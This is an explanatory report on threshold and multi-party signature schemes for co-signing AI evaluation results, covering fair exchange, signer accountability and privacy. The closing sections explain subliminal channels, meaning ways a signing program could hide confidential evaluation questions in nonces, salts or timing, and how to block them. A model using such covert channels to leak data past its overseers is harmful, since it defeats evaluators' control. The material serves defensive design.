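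ROAST can't help when fewer than t parties are willing to sign, so any party can still veto under 3-of-3. It also leaves old sessions open. In the example above, the evaluator has already answered in the first session, so the developer could complete that signature a month later if it had kept its nonces and received the evaluator's part.

A panel of three usually does not need ROAST, because its members can agree by phone which two will sign and then run FROST once. Threshold BLS avoids the problem because each member's part of the signature does not depend on which other members sign.

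### Who gets the finished signature first?

In the earlier FROST example, the developer and the institute each produced a signature share of 9. Suppose the developer is also the coordinator. It receives the institute's share, adds its own and has a finished signature, while the institute has only its own share. The developer can publish the signature, delete it or keep it for later.

Signing without a coordinator, as the IRTF's FROST specification allows, doesn't solve the problem, because one party can wait for everyone else's shares before it sends its own. Separate signatures have the same weakness if the parties exchange them in private.

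*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a stockbroker who has a buyer's signed commitment but hasn't yet completed the trade. She can look for the shares at a lower price and cancel if she doesn't find them. A developer with the evaluator's approval of a score of 62 per cent could similarly wait for a competitor's score, then publish its own if the competitor gets 50 or withhold it if the competitor gets 80.

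The panel can shorten this wait by putting a last release date in the statement. Readers would then reject a co-signature that first appeared in a public log after that date. Making the institute the coordinator also helps if it has no stake in the score.

### Fair exchange and its limits

An exchange is fair if either both parties get what they were promised or neither does. Chadha and colleagues note that no two-party protocol with a fixed number of messages can guarantee this. The reason is roughly that each message gives something only to its recipient. Neither party has the other's signature in usable form before the first message, and both do after the last. One party must therefore get a usable signature first, and it can then stop sending messages before the other party gets one.

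A trusted third party can solve this by collecting both items before forwarding either. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. The strangers send their signed identity cards to someone they both trust, who passes them on once both have arrived. The institute could do this with the developer's and the evaluator's signatures, but it would have to take part in every release.

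In an optimistic protocol, the third party steps in only if something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed one that works with ordinary signatures, including Schnorr's. It relies on a promise that the other side can check. The developer makes a Schnorr signature (R, z) with its own key but holds back z. It sends the evaluator three things:

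- R and u = g^z,
- the number z, encrypted so that only the institute can read it,
- a proof that the encrypted number is the exponent behind u.

The evaluator checks that u = R · Y^c, as in an ordinary Schnorr check. It then knows that the institute could complete the signature, but can't find z on its own. In the first Schnorr example, the developer would send R = 16 and u = 2^3 = 8, and encrypt the 3.

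In outline, the developer sends a promise, the evaluator replies with its own, and then both send their real signatures. If one party stops after the promises, the other can ask the institute to decrypt the missing signature. If the evaluator never replies to the developer's promise, the developer can ask the institute to cancel the exchange. Either party can therefore end the exchange without the other's help, and the protocol needs no synchronised clocks. It typically takes a few rounds and a few kilobytes of data.

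A 2-of-3 rule offers a similar remedy. If the developer withholds a finished signature, the evaluator can ask the institute to co-sign the same statement. But the institute then has a vote on every result, and it and the evaluator can approve one that the developer never accepted. In the optimistic protocol, the institute can only complete an exchange that the developer and the evaluator had both begun.

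Even these protocols leave some advantage to one side. Chadha and colleagues prove that whenever a party waits before calling the third party, the opponent can gain control over the outcome during that time. The best a protocol can do is prevent the opponent from proving to outsiders that it has this control. For example, the developer could still decide whether the release goes through, but it couldn't show a competitor evidence that the evaluator had committed itself. A panel can limit the advantage by agreeing to call the institute after one day.

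### What a missing signature tells outsiders

Outsiders can learn very little from a missing co-signature alone. A party may have refused, lost its share, or received the others' parts and withheld the result. The test may also never have taken place.

In the IACR's case, the public election page showed which two trustees had submitted their parts and which one had not, but it didn't give the reason. An evaluation panel could keep a similar page that listed every planned round and who had responded, without revealing the score.

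A deadline lets readers learn more from a panel's silence. Suppose the signed plan for round 7 requires either a release or an explanation by 15 December. If nothing has appeared by 16 December, readers know that the panel has broken its own rule, but not who is responsible.

A signed refusal shows which party refused. It states that the party received the request for round 7 and will not approve the release, and gives the date and perhaps a reason. The party should sign with its own key, because it can't sign alone with the shared key. The refusal should identify the round and the plan but leave out the hash of the release statement, because readers could use the hash to guess the score.

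Readers may still infer something about the score from a refusal. If a developer has approved every good result and then refuses one, readers will probably assume that it was bad. A developer that refuses because the answer sheet was wrong therefore has reason to prove the error, for instance by letting the institute examine the sheet in confidence and publish a finding.

A party can also decline to sign a refusal. The plan could treat silence as refusal and require the institute to publish a signed notice naming whoever failed to answer. The developer might then claim it never received the request. To prevent this, the institute could post each request in a public log that all parties have agreed to watch.

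The plan can also let a result through if nobody objects by a deadline. For example, a release might need all three signatures before the deadline but only two afterwards, unless the third party had filed a signed refusal. With separate signatures, the reader's program can apply this rule using the log's dates. With threshold signatures, the panel would need a second key with a 2-of-3 rule, and readers would have to reject any signature made with that key that appeared in the log before the deadline.

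## Can an outsider tell which parties approved?

A reader who finds a valid co-signature from a 2-of-3 panel knows that two parties approved the result, but not necessarily which two. This can matter because a good score that the developer and the institute released over the evaluator's objection deserves less trust than one the evaluator approved.

Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, distinguish two kinds of threshold signature. A private signature reveals nothing about which parties signed or how many were required to sign. An accountable signature identifies every party that signed, and no group of signers can produce one that identifies someone outside the group. Their definition of a threshold signature includes a list of separate signatures of which at least t must be valid. They call this the trivial accountable scheme and note that Bitcoin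 wallets use it widely.

Privacy is defined with a guessing game. An outsider chooses some statements and names two possible quorums for each. A hidden coin toss decides whether the first quorum signs every time or the second does. The outsider sees the signatures and has to guess the result of the toss. The scheme is private if nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. The two quorums can differ in size, so the game also tests whether the signatures reveal the threshold. In a second version, the guesser holds every party's signing key, which covers members who want to know what their colleagues signed.

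The test for accountability allows a much stronger attacker, which may control any number of signers, even a full quorum. The attacker wins if it produces a valid signature that traces to nobody, or to a party that it doesn't control and that never approved the statement.

### Three pairs, one signature

In the earlier FROST example, the developer and the institute produced the signature R = 18, z = 7 under the group public key 13. Suppose the developer had signed the same statement with the evaluator instead. Their Lagrange coefficients would be 2 and 10, and their signing shares would be 10 and 2.

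| | Developer (party 1) | Evaluator (party 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined nonce | 1 | 5 |
| Key term | 8·2·10 = 160, or 6 | 8·10·2 = 160, or 6 |
| Signature share | 1 + 6 = 7 | 5 + 6 = 11, or 0 |

The combined nonces add up to 6, so R is again 2^6 = 18. The challenge depends only on R, the public key and the statement, so it is again 8. The signature shares add up to 7. This pair produced the same signature as the other pair, so no test can distinguish the two.

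In a real group, two sessions would practically never produce the same R. But any pair could have produced any given signature, with equal probability, because for every nonce the developer might pick, exactly one partner nonce gives the right sum. Even unlimited computing power would not help an outsider tell which pair signed. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* points out that R depends on who took part, but only the party that made a contribution to R knows its exponent.

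Threshold BLS is an even simpler way to hide which parties signed, because each statement has only one valid signature under a given key. In the toy group, that signature was 12 whichever pair signed.

The parties usually know more than an outsider. A FROST signer sees the other members' numbers in the list of commitments and can later recognise the signature by its R. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a party that did not sign knows that the other two did.

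Outsiders can sometimes work it out in the same way. If the developer publicly objects to a score and readers believe it did not sign, they can infer that the evaluator and the institute did. With a t-of-n panel, outsiders can identify the signers once n − t parties convincingly say they did not sign. Under 3-of-3, or any other rule that requires everyone, a valid signature shows that all the members signed, provided the rule and the members are public. The release statement described earlier includes the rule, so a private signature is useful only to a panel that can release results without some of its members.

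### Accountable subgroups and framing

The idea of an accountable signature goes back to *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001). Cryptographers had proposed multi-signature schemes for years without defining what they should achieve, and several had been broken. The paper requires two properties. First, any subgroup of the members should be able to sign, leaving the reader to decide whether that subgroup is sufficient. For example, a company might require signatures from either the chief executive or three senior vice-presidents. Second, anyone should be able to identify the individual signers from the signed document, without help from a trusted third party.

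Micali and colleagues model correct behaviour on a simple but bulky method in which each party uses its own key to sign the statement together with a list of all the signers. Their own scheme gives the same assurance in a single Schnorr signature, which the signers produce in three rounds.

Attaching a list of names to a threshold signature doesn't prove who approved the result. Suppose the evaluator and the institute sign a result with their shares of the group key and then write "approved by the developer and the evaluator" underneath. The signature is valid, and an outsider can't tell from it that the note is false, because every pair's signatures look alike. The two have framed the developer, making it appear to have signed something it did not, and have hidden the institute's part. In a 3-of-6 group, three members could sign and name the other three as the signers.

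Moving the names into the release statement helps somewhat, because an honest party will refuse to sign a false list. Falsely naming a party then takes a full quorum of dishonest signers, which is only two under a 2-of-3 rule. A reader who doesn't trust the list can still work out a minimum number of genuine names. The named quorum and the real one each have t of the n parties, so they share at least 2t − n members. At least one of the two names on a 2-of-3 release is therefore genuine, as are at least four of the seven on a 7-of-10 release.

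When the parties have keys of their own, different pairs leave different marks. In the toy group, let the developer's secret key be 7, the evaluator's 2 and the institute's 3, so their public keys are 13, 4 and 8. The developer and the evaluator sign with the nonces 4 and 6, which gives R = 2^10 = 12. If the challenge is 3, their answers are 4 + 3·7 = 25, or 3, and 6 + 3·2 = 12, or 1, so z = 4. A reader computes 2^4 = 16 and compares it with R times the pair's merged key raised to the challenge:

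| Pair | Merged key | R · key^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator | 13·4 = 6 | 12·6^3 = 16 |
| Developer and institute | 13·8 = 12 | 12·12^3 = 13 |
| Evaluator and institute | 4·8 = 9 | 12·9^3 = 8 |

Only the true pair matches. The 2001 scheme also hashes the list of signers into the challenge, so changing a name on the list changes the challenge too.

*Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, by Boneh, Partap and Waters, gives the modern definition of accountability, which requires that even n − 1 corrupt parties working together cannot frame the remaining one. Proof-of-stake blockchains depend on this because they confiscate the deposits of validators who sign conflicting records. The same paper notes that hinTS, the scheme with silent setup, is not accountable as published, though a longer signature could make it so.

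An accountable signature can still omit someone who approved. Micali and colleagues imagine a clerk who collects signatures and decides afterwards which to include. A member who wants a document released but would rather not be held accountable for it sends her signature to the clerk, who uses it only if there are too few others. The coordinator of a merged BLS signature could do the same. If all three parties approved a result under a 2-of-3 rule, the coordinator could publish the bitmap 110, which correctly shows two approvals but leaves out the institute's. The panel can prevent this by fixing the list of signers before anyone signs and including it in the release statement, but it would then have to start again if one of them dropped out.

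### What the public learns from each scheme

The table assumes that the public sees only the signature and whatever it needs to check it.

| Scheme | Which parties signed? | What is the threshold? | Who are the members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| BLS with a signer list | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| MuSig2, members' keys published | Visible (all of them) | Visible (all must sign) | Visible |
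| MuSig2, merged key only | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| FROST | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Threshold BLS | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| TAPS | Hidden from all but a tracer | Hidden | A list of keys, possibly with dummies |

MuSig2 needs two rows because it can either reveal or hide who signed. Of two guides for Bitcoin developers, Blockchain Commons' *FROST vs MuSig2* calls it accountable because a reader can always see who signed, while Spark's *Bitcoin Signature Schemes Compared* calls it private because an observer can't tell one signer from a hundred. Both can be right, because the merged key looks like any other key, but anyone who has the list of members' keys can recompute it and see that everyone on the list must have signed. Any member can therefore reveal who made every past signature by publishing the list.

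A panel that uses FROST or threshold BLS would normally announce its members and how many of them must sign, and the public record of its key generation would show both. But outsiders would not be able to tell which members produced each signature.

### Proving or denying participation later

A finished FROST signature does not show who made it, but the messages from the signing session do. *LaTSEC* (2026) describes the test for bad signature shares as a notable feature of FROST. The test also works on a successful session, so someone who kept the messages could use it a year later to show a journalist which parties signed.

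Suppose the institute has kept the list of commitments from its session with the developer, along with its own signature share, 9. The published signature has z = 7. The institute subtracts 9 from 7 and gets −2, which is 9 modulo 11. This is the developer's signature share, and it passes the check against the developer's public share, as it did in the earlier example. Blockchain Commons says FROST signers can deny their part unless several parties conspire to reveal it. But with a quorum of two, either signer can reveal the other's part alone. In a larger quorum, the coordinator can reveal who signed, and so can any member if the parties sent their shares to one another.

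The institute could not have faked the record alone, because it would have had to answer a challenge for the developer's public share without knowing the matching signing share, which is as hard as forging a Schnorr signature. But the institute and the evaluator could have faked it together. Their signing shares, 5 and 2, determine the line 7 + 3x and therefore the developer's share, 10. They could run a whole session with one of them acting as the developer, and every check would pass. The session in this section's first table, where the developer's signature share is 7, could have been faked this way.

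They would have to plan this before signing. The binding factors are hashes of the full list of commitments, so finding a second list that fits an existing signature is hopeless. (If every party's second commitment were 1, the binding factors would have no effect and a second list would be easy to make. But the protocol rejects such commitments, as CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography II* describes.)

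The developer can therefore dispute any such record by claiming that the other two made it up, and outsiders can't tell whether this is true. A developer that really stayed out can't prove it either, because an honest signer that deletes its nonces and commitments after use would also have no records of the session.

Records from threshold BLS are even weaker evidence, because a single party can fabricate them. Suppose the evaluator and the institute signed a statement with M = 8 and published the signature, 12. The evaluator's own part is 18. If the developer had been its partner, the developer's part squared times 18^10 would have to equal 12 modulo 23. Since 18^10 is 9 modulo 23, the square must be 12/9, which is also 9, and the developer's part must be 3. The developer would have sent this same value, but the evaluator computed it without the developer's help. In general, t − 1 parties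 can use a published signature to compute everybody else's part, so a stored part doesn't prove who signed.

A better record requires each party to sign its messages in the session with a separate key that it alone holds. The other parties then can't forge those messages, even if they all work together. The panel would publish a signature that doesn't reveal which parties approved, and keep on file the signed messages, which can be traced to each party.

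Records of who signed may be incomplete, however. Boneh and Komlo consider a coordinator that records the quorum for every signature it makes. A dishonest quorum could get the coordinator to omit an entry, or could delete it afterwards, leaving a valid signature that nobody could trace to its signers. Records of failed sessions can also mislead. A dishonest coordinator can make an honest party look guilty, as described earlier, and CertiK shows that without a coordinator any party can do the same by sending different commitments to different members. If at least two parties are honest, they could detect this by comparing the commitments in an extra round before anyone responds.

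### How TAPS hides the signers from everyone but a tracer

Boneh and Komlo propose a threshold, accountable and private signature (TAPS). The public learns nothing about the quorum, but anyone who holds a secret tracing key can identify it from the signature alone. Unlike a file of signed messages, TAPS guarantees that every valid signature can be traced.

The general recipe has three parts. The parties make an accountable signature, the coordinator encrypts it so that only the tracer can read it, and the coordinator adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the encrypted signature is valid without showing it to them. Proving this about a whole encrypted signature takes a lot of computation, so Boneh and Komlo also designed a faster version for Schnorr signatures:

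1. Each party has its own key pair. The panel publishes the public keys, a public key for the tracer and an encrypted copy of the threshold.
2. A quorum makes an accountable Schnorr signature (R, z), as in the example with the three pairs.
3. The coordinator publishes R as it is, since R is a product of random elements and gives nothing away. It encrypts g^z to the tracer's key and discards z.
4. It makes the zero-knowledge proof.
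5. It signs the package with a key of its own.

The coordinator has to hide z because anyone who knows it can find the signers. In the example, z = 4 gives 2^4 = 16, and the developer and the evaluator are the only pair with 16 in the table.

Let the tracer's secret key be 5, so that its public key is 2^5 = 9. The coordinator picks a random number, say 3, and publishes two values:

2^3 = 8 and 16·9^3 = 16·16 = 256, which is 3 modulo 23.

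The tracer computes 8^5 = 16 modulo 23 and divides the second value by it. Dividing by 16 means multiplying by 13, so the result is 3·13 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23. The tracer then tries each pair of parties in turn and finds that the developer and the evaluator match this result. This type of encryption is called ElGamal.

The proof in step 4 uses one hidden number per party, which is 1 if the party signed and 0 if not. It shows that the encrypted value belongs to a valid signature by the parties marked 1, that the coordinator encrypted it to the right key, that the hidden numbers add up to the threshold, and that each of them is 0 or 1. Without the last condition, the developer could sign alone by entering 2 for itself and 0 for the others. The sum would still be right, and the merged key would be 13^2, whose secret key is twice the developer's own.

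The coordinator's signature in step 5 protects privacy. Without it, an outsider could alter a published signature slightly, submit the altered copy to the tracer as a new case and learn about the original from the answer. Someone who steals the coordinator's key can threaten the signers' anonymity but can't forge an approval or frame anyone.

For n parties, the public key has 2n + 4 group elements, and the signature has n + 4 group elements and 2n + 5 numbers. The table gives the sizes in bytes for five parties, counting 32 bytes for each element or number and adding 64 bytes for the coordinator's signature.

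| | Group elements | Numbers | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 14 | 0 | 448 |
| Signature | 9 | 15 | 768 |
| Coordinator's signature | | | 64 |

A signature is 832 bytes in total. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three separate signatures would take 192 bytes, so hiding the names makes the approval about four times as long, though still shorter than most emails. The length is the same for every threshold, which is necessary to keep the threshold secret. Another version of the proof makes signatures about 40 times shorter when there are many parties, but the tracer must then do roughly a million group operations for every 40 parties.

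An evaluation panel would probably not want to hide its threshold, because readers need to know what rule a release satisfied. It could publish the threshold with the random number used to encrypt it, and anyone could check that the two match the public key. The method also extends to rules that treat parties differently, such as requiring two signatures from one group of organisations and one from another.

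### Who should hold the tracing key?

Boneh and Komlo have in mind a single organisation that keeps the tracing key in something like a safe deposit box and retrieves it after a fraudulent transfer. Rival organisations have no such shared place to keep it. If a developer held the key, it could look up who had approved each unflattering score and put pressure on them. If the evaluator held it, the other parties would have to trust the evaluator to open signatures only for a good reason, and not to deliberately lose the key when a signature was embarrassing.

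On a panel of three, this hardly matters among the members, because each can usually work out who signed. It matters more on a panel of ten, or if the members want to stay anonymous to outsiders but still answer to a court. The simplest solution is to split the tracing key like a signing key, so that, for example, any four of six trustees can trace a signature together. Boneh and Komlo mention this possibility, and two later schemes by overlapping groups of researchers develop similar ideas.

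*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DeTAPS, a scheme in which tracing a signature to its signers requires the consent of several notaries. When a quorum signs, it also chooses notaries from an approved pool, and the notaries' names stay secret. Each notary must contribute a partial decryption before anyone can read the encrypted accountable signature. Li and colleagues compare this to freezing a company's assets over criminal activity, a sanction that authorities such as the police and a finance department should approve.

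DeTAPS also replaces the single coordinator and single tracer with computers on a blockchain run by authorised organisations. The blockchain's consensus process picks which computer does each job, so an attacker can't tell in advance which one to target. The computers do this work inside Intel SGX2 enclaves, which are meant to hide the quorum and both thresholds even from the computers' owners.

With five signers or five notaries, the enclave took 86 milliseconds to combine a signature and 38 milliseconds to trace one. Checking a signature took about 10 milliseconds. The coordinator's output was about 18 kilobytes, and each signer's blockchain transaction was 1.34 megabytes, far more than anything else in this comparison.

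The 2025 attacks on Intel's enclaves are a serious problem for this design. An attacker who broke into the coordinator's enclave could learn who had signed, though the scheme's security proof still rules out forged approvals and framing.

*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes HiTAPS, which needs neither enclaves nor a blockchain. The signers name witnesses, who act much like notaries. The coordinator encrypts the signature to the witnesses and posts it on a public bulletin board, with a tag for each witness that only that witness can recognise. When somebody requests a trace, each witness looks for its tag, checks the signature and decides whether the trace is justified. If enough witnesses agree, the tracer combines their partial decryptions.

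| | HiTAPS | HiTAPS2 (optimised) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a signature, 5 signers | 217 ms | 137 ms |
| Tracing a signature, 5 witnesses | 370 ms | About 260 ms |
| Checking a signature | 131 to 928 ms, rising with the number of witnesses | About 41 ms |

These times come from a laptop processor and the DeTAPS times from a server, so comparing them doesn't show which scheme is faster. Either would be fast enough for a panel that releases a few results a month. HiTAPS still relies on one coordinator, which learns who signed and who the witnesses are.

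In both schemes, the signers choose the people who can later expose them, and making the schemes faster would not change this. A developer and an institute that planned to release a false score could pick notaries or witnesses who would never agree to a trace. To prevent this, a panel of rivals would have to write the list of witnesses into its agreement, or at least limit the pool so that no quorum could choose only witnesses friendly to it.

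### Reasons for names and reasons for secrecy

Micali and colleagues warn that anonymity can encourage cheating, and that some senior officers will sign away their company's assets if they have a mathematical guarantee that nobody will find out who did it. Boneh and Komlo make a similar point about a bank where any three of five executives can authorise a transfer. After a fraudulent transfer, the bank will want to know which three executives authorised it.

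Readers of evaluation results have a further reason to want the signers' names, because who approved a score affects how much to trust it. Developers have an interest in high scores, so an evaluator's signature on a high score counts for more than the developer's. On a low score, the developer's signature counts for more, because it is close to an admission. A private signature under a 2-of-3 rule hides which two parties signed, so readers can't make either judgement. Over several years, names would also show whether an institute had ever sided against the developer.

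A treaty body would have more at stake. In the proposals for AI chips that enforce agreed rules, states would sign changes to those rules. A state bound by a change would want to know who had voted for it, and the treaty might entitle it to know. If the treaty required approval from each of two rival blocs, a private signature from a plain threshold key could not show that both had approved. The parties would have to build the requirement into the key or use TAPS with a rule for each bloc.

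The first reason to hide who signed is security. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a web server whose key is divided among several machines. An attacker can't learn from a private signature how many machines they need to break into or which ones are online. But if a panel names its signers every month, attackers can see which two organisations usually respond and whose key shares are worth stealing.

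Signers may also have reason to fear being identified. An evaluator that depends on a developer for early access to its models might hesitate to put its name to a damaging score. A government might be willing to confirm that a foreign company's model failed a safety test, but not publicly during trade talks. A firm might want to support a finding about a competitor without starting a public quarrel. If these parties can only sign openly, some will not sign, and the public will see fewer results.

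Hiding who signed protects a party only if enough others could plausibly have signed in its place. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and an institute form a 2-of-3 panel, and the developer has obvious reasons to object to a damaging result. If the panel approves it, outsiders can guess that the evaluator and the institute signed, whatever scheme the panel uses. A government worried about being identified is much better protected on a panel of ten with a threshold of four.

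For three organisations, separate named signatures are the natural choice. If one of them needs temporary anonymity, the panel can publish a threshold signature and have each signer deposit an ordinary signature on the same statement with a notary, who releases them on a fixed date or by court order. This takes no new cryptography, but readers have to trust the notary that the right signatures were deposited, which they could check for themselves with TAPS.

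## Can a signature carry confidential information out?

The signer of a Schnorr signature picks a random nonce, and readers can't check how. A dishonest signer can choose a nonce that encodes a message, and the signature will still be valid and look like any other. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. In an AI evaluation, a signing program with access to the evaluator's questions could use one to leak them in an approval that everybody expects to become public.

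### Nuclear treaties and the first hidden channels

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, came across the problem while working on how to verify nuclear treaties. To monitor a test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union would put seismic sensors on each other's territory. The monitoring country needed proof that nobody had altered the readings, while the host country needed to know that the sensors' messages contained only the agreed readings.

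*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a system in which a sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key. The host holds a second key that can decrypt messages but not create them, and it reads each message before forwarding it. But the sensor's builders could secretly give it two encryption keys whose outputs both decrypt to the same reading. The host would see what it expected, while the receiver could work out which key the sensor had used and so learn one extra bit.

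The discovery came from a plan to count missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering in 1978 how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. As ScienceBlogs (2018) describes the plan, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos. Each silo would have a sealed device with a Soviet cryptographic module that reported whether a missile was present. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, so the module could have revealed the location of each missile it detected. The plan was never carried out, apparently because of its cost. One reader of the ScienceBlogs article doubted that Simmons, writing 20 years later, had remembered the treaty and the type of missile correctly.

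Simmons named the subliminal channel in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), which compares the host to a warden who reads all the messages between two prisoners. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he addressed forgery by chaining several authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to collude to forge the data undetectably, much as with an n-of-n co-signature.

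### What a reader can recover from a Schnorr signature

A Schnorr signature contains z = r + c·s, so anyone who knows the secret key s can compute the nonce:

r = z − c·s.

In the first Schnorr example, the key was 7, the challenge was 3 and z was 3. An accomplice who knows the key can recover the nonce by computing 3 − 3·7 = −18, which is 4 modulo 11. The signer could have chosen that nonce to be its message. In a real group, the nonce has room for about 252 bits, or 31 characters of text. The signer would need to encrypt the message first, because anyone who guesses the nonce can compute the key.

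Simmons demonstrated this channel in ElGamal signatures, a forerunner of Schnorr's. His paper *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* notes that an accomplice who has the key can also forge the signer's signature, so the two must trust each other completely.

A dishonest manufacturer can get the key from a single signature. *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques* (Wuille, 2020) describes a rigged hardware wallet that computes each nonce by hashing the message with a secret its maker planted. The maker can compute the same nonce and solve for the key, and the wallet's owner can't see anything wrong. In the example, knowing that r = 4 gives s = (3 − 4)/3, which is 7 modulo 11.

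A smaller channel needs no shared key. The signer tries one nonce after another until R = g^r ends in the bits it wants to send. To send the bits 10 in the toy group, it might first try r = 4, which gives R = 16, or 10000 in binary. That ends in 00, so it discards the nonce and tries r = 6, which gives R = 18, or 10010. Anyone who knows to check the last two bits can read the message.

Each extra bit hidden in a signature doubles the number of tries a signer needs. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate in *The Newton Channel* that ten bits take about a thousand tries. If each try takes about 80 microseconds, the time a laptop needs to check an ECDSA signature, ten bits take less than a tenth of a second, 20 bits less than a minute and a half, and 30 bits about a day. Wuille notes that even a few bits per signature could eventually leak a whole key. He adds that the signer and an accomplice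 can encrypt the bits so that they look random to everyone else.

Anderson and colleagues also found a larger channel in ElGamal signatures. It works when the size of the group has small factors, so it doesn't work in the prime-order groups that FROST requires.

### What remains in FROST

FROST's equations show how far a signature can still leak confidential information when several parties sign. The derivation here is informal and has no security proof.

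In the earlier FROST example, the developer and the institute produced R = 18 and z = 7 with the challenge 8. Someone who knows the group's secret key, 7, can compute 7 − 8·7 = −49, which is 6 modulo 11. This is the sum of the developer's combined nonce, 10, and the institute's, 7, modulo 11. If the institute chose its nonces at random and kept them secret, that person learns nothing from the 6 about the developer's 10. One honest signer is therefore enough to prevent the 252-bit channel from carrying information to people who see only the finished signature.

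The party that commits last can still use the smaller channel. Suppose the institute has sent its commitments and the developer already knows the release statement. The developer can pick two nonces, compute the resulting R, and start again if R doesn't end in the bits it wants to send. Ten bits again take about a thousand tries, though each try requires more computation than in an ordinary Schnorr signature. The institute sees only the commitments the developer finally sends.

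The parties can prevent this by exchanging commitments before the release statement exists. R depends on the statement through the binding factors, so the developer can't predict R if the statement will include something unpredictable, such as the hash of the enclave's certificate. The extra round of hashed commitments described earlier would also work. Either way, a party could still abandon a session whose R it didn't like and try again.

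The coordinator receives more than the public does. A party can hide bits in its own commitments by retrying nonces, whatever order the parties commit in. It can hide much more in its signature share, z_i = d_i + b_i·v_i + c·L_i·s_i. Suppose the coordinator is the developer's accomplice, knows its signing share, 10, and has agreed with it that the second nonce will be 2. The developer's signature share was 9, its binding factor 3 and its Lagrange coefficient 7. The coordinator computes

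9 − 8·7·10 − 3·2 = −557, which is 4 modulo 11.

This is the developer's first nonce, which in a real group could again carry about 252 bits. The institute's randomness doesn't hide it, because the developer alone produces the signature share. If the parties encrypt their messages to an honest coordinator that publishes only the finished signature, an outside accomplice never sees the signature shares.

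### Why BLS leaves no room in the signature

A BLS signer has no nonce to choose. The reader checks that e(g, S) = e(A, M), where the public key A and the statement's hash M determine the right-hand side. Every possible S gives a different value on the left, so exactly one signature can pass. In the toy group, pairing 2 with S gives S, so with the public key 13 and M = 8, only S = 12 is valid, and every reader will reject anything else a dishonest signer sends.

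Uniqueness is a stronger property than determinism. Komlo and Goldberg describe BLS as deterministic, and ordinary Ed25519 is also deterministic if the signer follows the rules. But a dishonest Ed25519 signer can choose any nonce, and readers will still accept the signature because each statement has a vast number of valid ones.

The reader's program has to enforce uniqueness. If it doesn't check that S belongs to the right group, it may accept several variants of the same signature, and a signer could hide bits by choosing among them.

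A merged BLS signature is unique for a given list of signers. A threshold BLS signature is the same whichever quorum makes it.

### Hiding information outside the signature

Even with BLS, the parties can hide information in other parts of a release.

| Where the bits are hidden | Bits available | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Which parties signed, 2-of-3 | 2 | Fix the signers in advance or use threshold BLS |
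| Which parties signed, 6-of-10 | About 8 | The same |
| The minute of publication within a day | About 10 | Publish at a set time |
| The number of refusals out of 500 | Almost 9 | Review the scoring code |
| A 128-bit salt | 128 | Compute the salt from numbers chosen before the run |

The first two rows count every set of signers large enough to approve a result, including those with more signers than necessary.

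The salt that hides the score is the largest channel for leaking confidential information. If the evaluation program chooses the salt, it can use 128 bits of confidential data instead of random bits, and the panel will publish them when it reveals the score. To prevent this, the developer and the evaluator can each submit a random number before the program has access to any secrets, and require the program to use the hash of both numbers as the salt. They can later check that the program used the correct salt.

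A signer can also hide bits in its public key by trying many secret keys. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, considers this a very limited leak, because the key stays the same from one signature to the next. He also notes that a party can send one bit by halting the protocol, but the warden will notice.

### Taking away the choice of nonce

Desmedt's remedy is to have the warden take part in choosing the random numbers. Wuille describes several versions for Schnorr signatures, in which a computer supervises a separate signing device. One works as follows:

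1. The computer picks a random number t and sends the device its hash.
2. The device computes a number k from its secret key, the message and the hash, and sends back g^k.
3. The computer reveals t.
4. The device checks t against the hash and signs with the nonce k + t.
5. The computer checks that R = g^k · g^t before it releases the signature.

In the toy group, if k = 4 and t = 5, the device first sends 16, and R has to be 16·9 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. The device fixed k before it knew t, so it couldn't steer R. An accomplice with the key would recover k + t = 9, but could learn nothing about k from it without t. Hashing t first protects the device, because a computer that asks for the same signature again with a different t gets a different k. If k stayed the same, the computer could calculate the key from the two answers.

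The method requires a second exchange of messages for every signature. Wuille also describes a version with one exchange, but it lets the device hide eight bits by trying about 256 nonces. Even with two exchanges, a device could fake a failure whenever the signature didn't carry the bits it was meant to leak. To send eight bits this way it would have to fail 255 times out of 256, so the owner should treat frequent failures as a sign of tampering. Wuille knew of no security proofs for these methods in 2020. *Nonce blinding protocol for hardware wallets and airgapped signers* describes a trial version for the BitBox02 hardware wallet. A FROST signer would have to adapt the method, since deterministic nonces are dangerous in joint signing.

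Signers can instead prove that they could not choose their nonces. The *MuSig-DN* proofs mentioned earlier tie each nonce to the message, everyone's public keys and an extra key that the signer has registered. The proofs were meant to protect honest signers from bad random number generators, but they also prevent a dishonest signer from choosing its nonce. A proof is 1,124 bytes long and takes 50 milliseconds to check. Making one takes about a second, which is acceptable for one approval a month. But every party has to sign, so a 2-of-3 panel would need a merged key for each pair. A signer could probably still hide bits in the random parts of the proof, but only its co-signers need to see the proof.

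Arctic is Komlo and Goldberg's deterministic threshold scheme. In groups of up to ten, each signer needs less than a millisecond of computing. The signers check one another's nonces together, which works only if most of them are honest, so at least three have to sign to tolerate one dishonest party. Komlo and Goldberg suggest that a group using a 2-of-3 rule could move to 3-of-4. The signers can detect that somebody cheated but can't identify the cheater.

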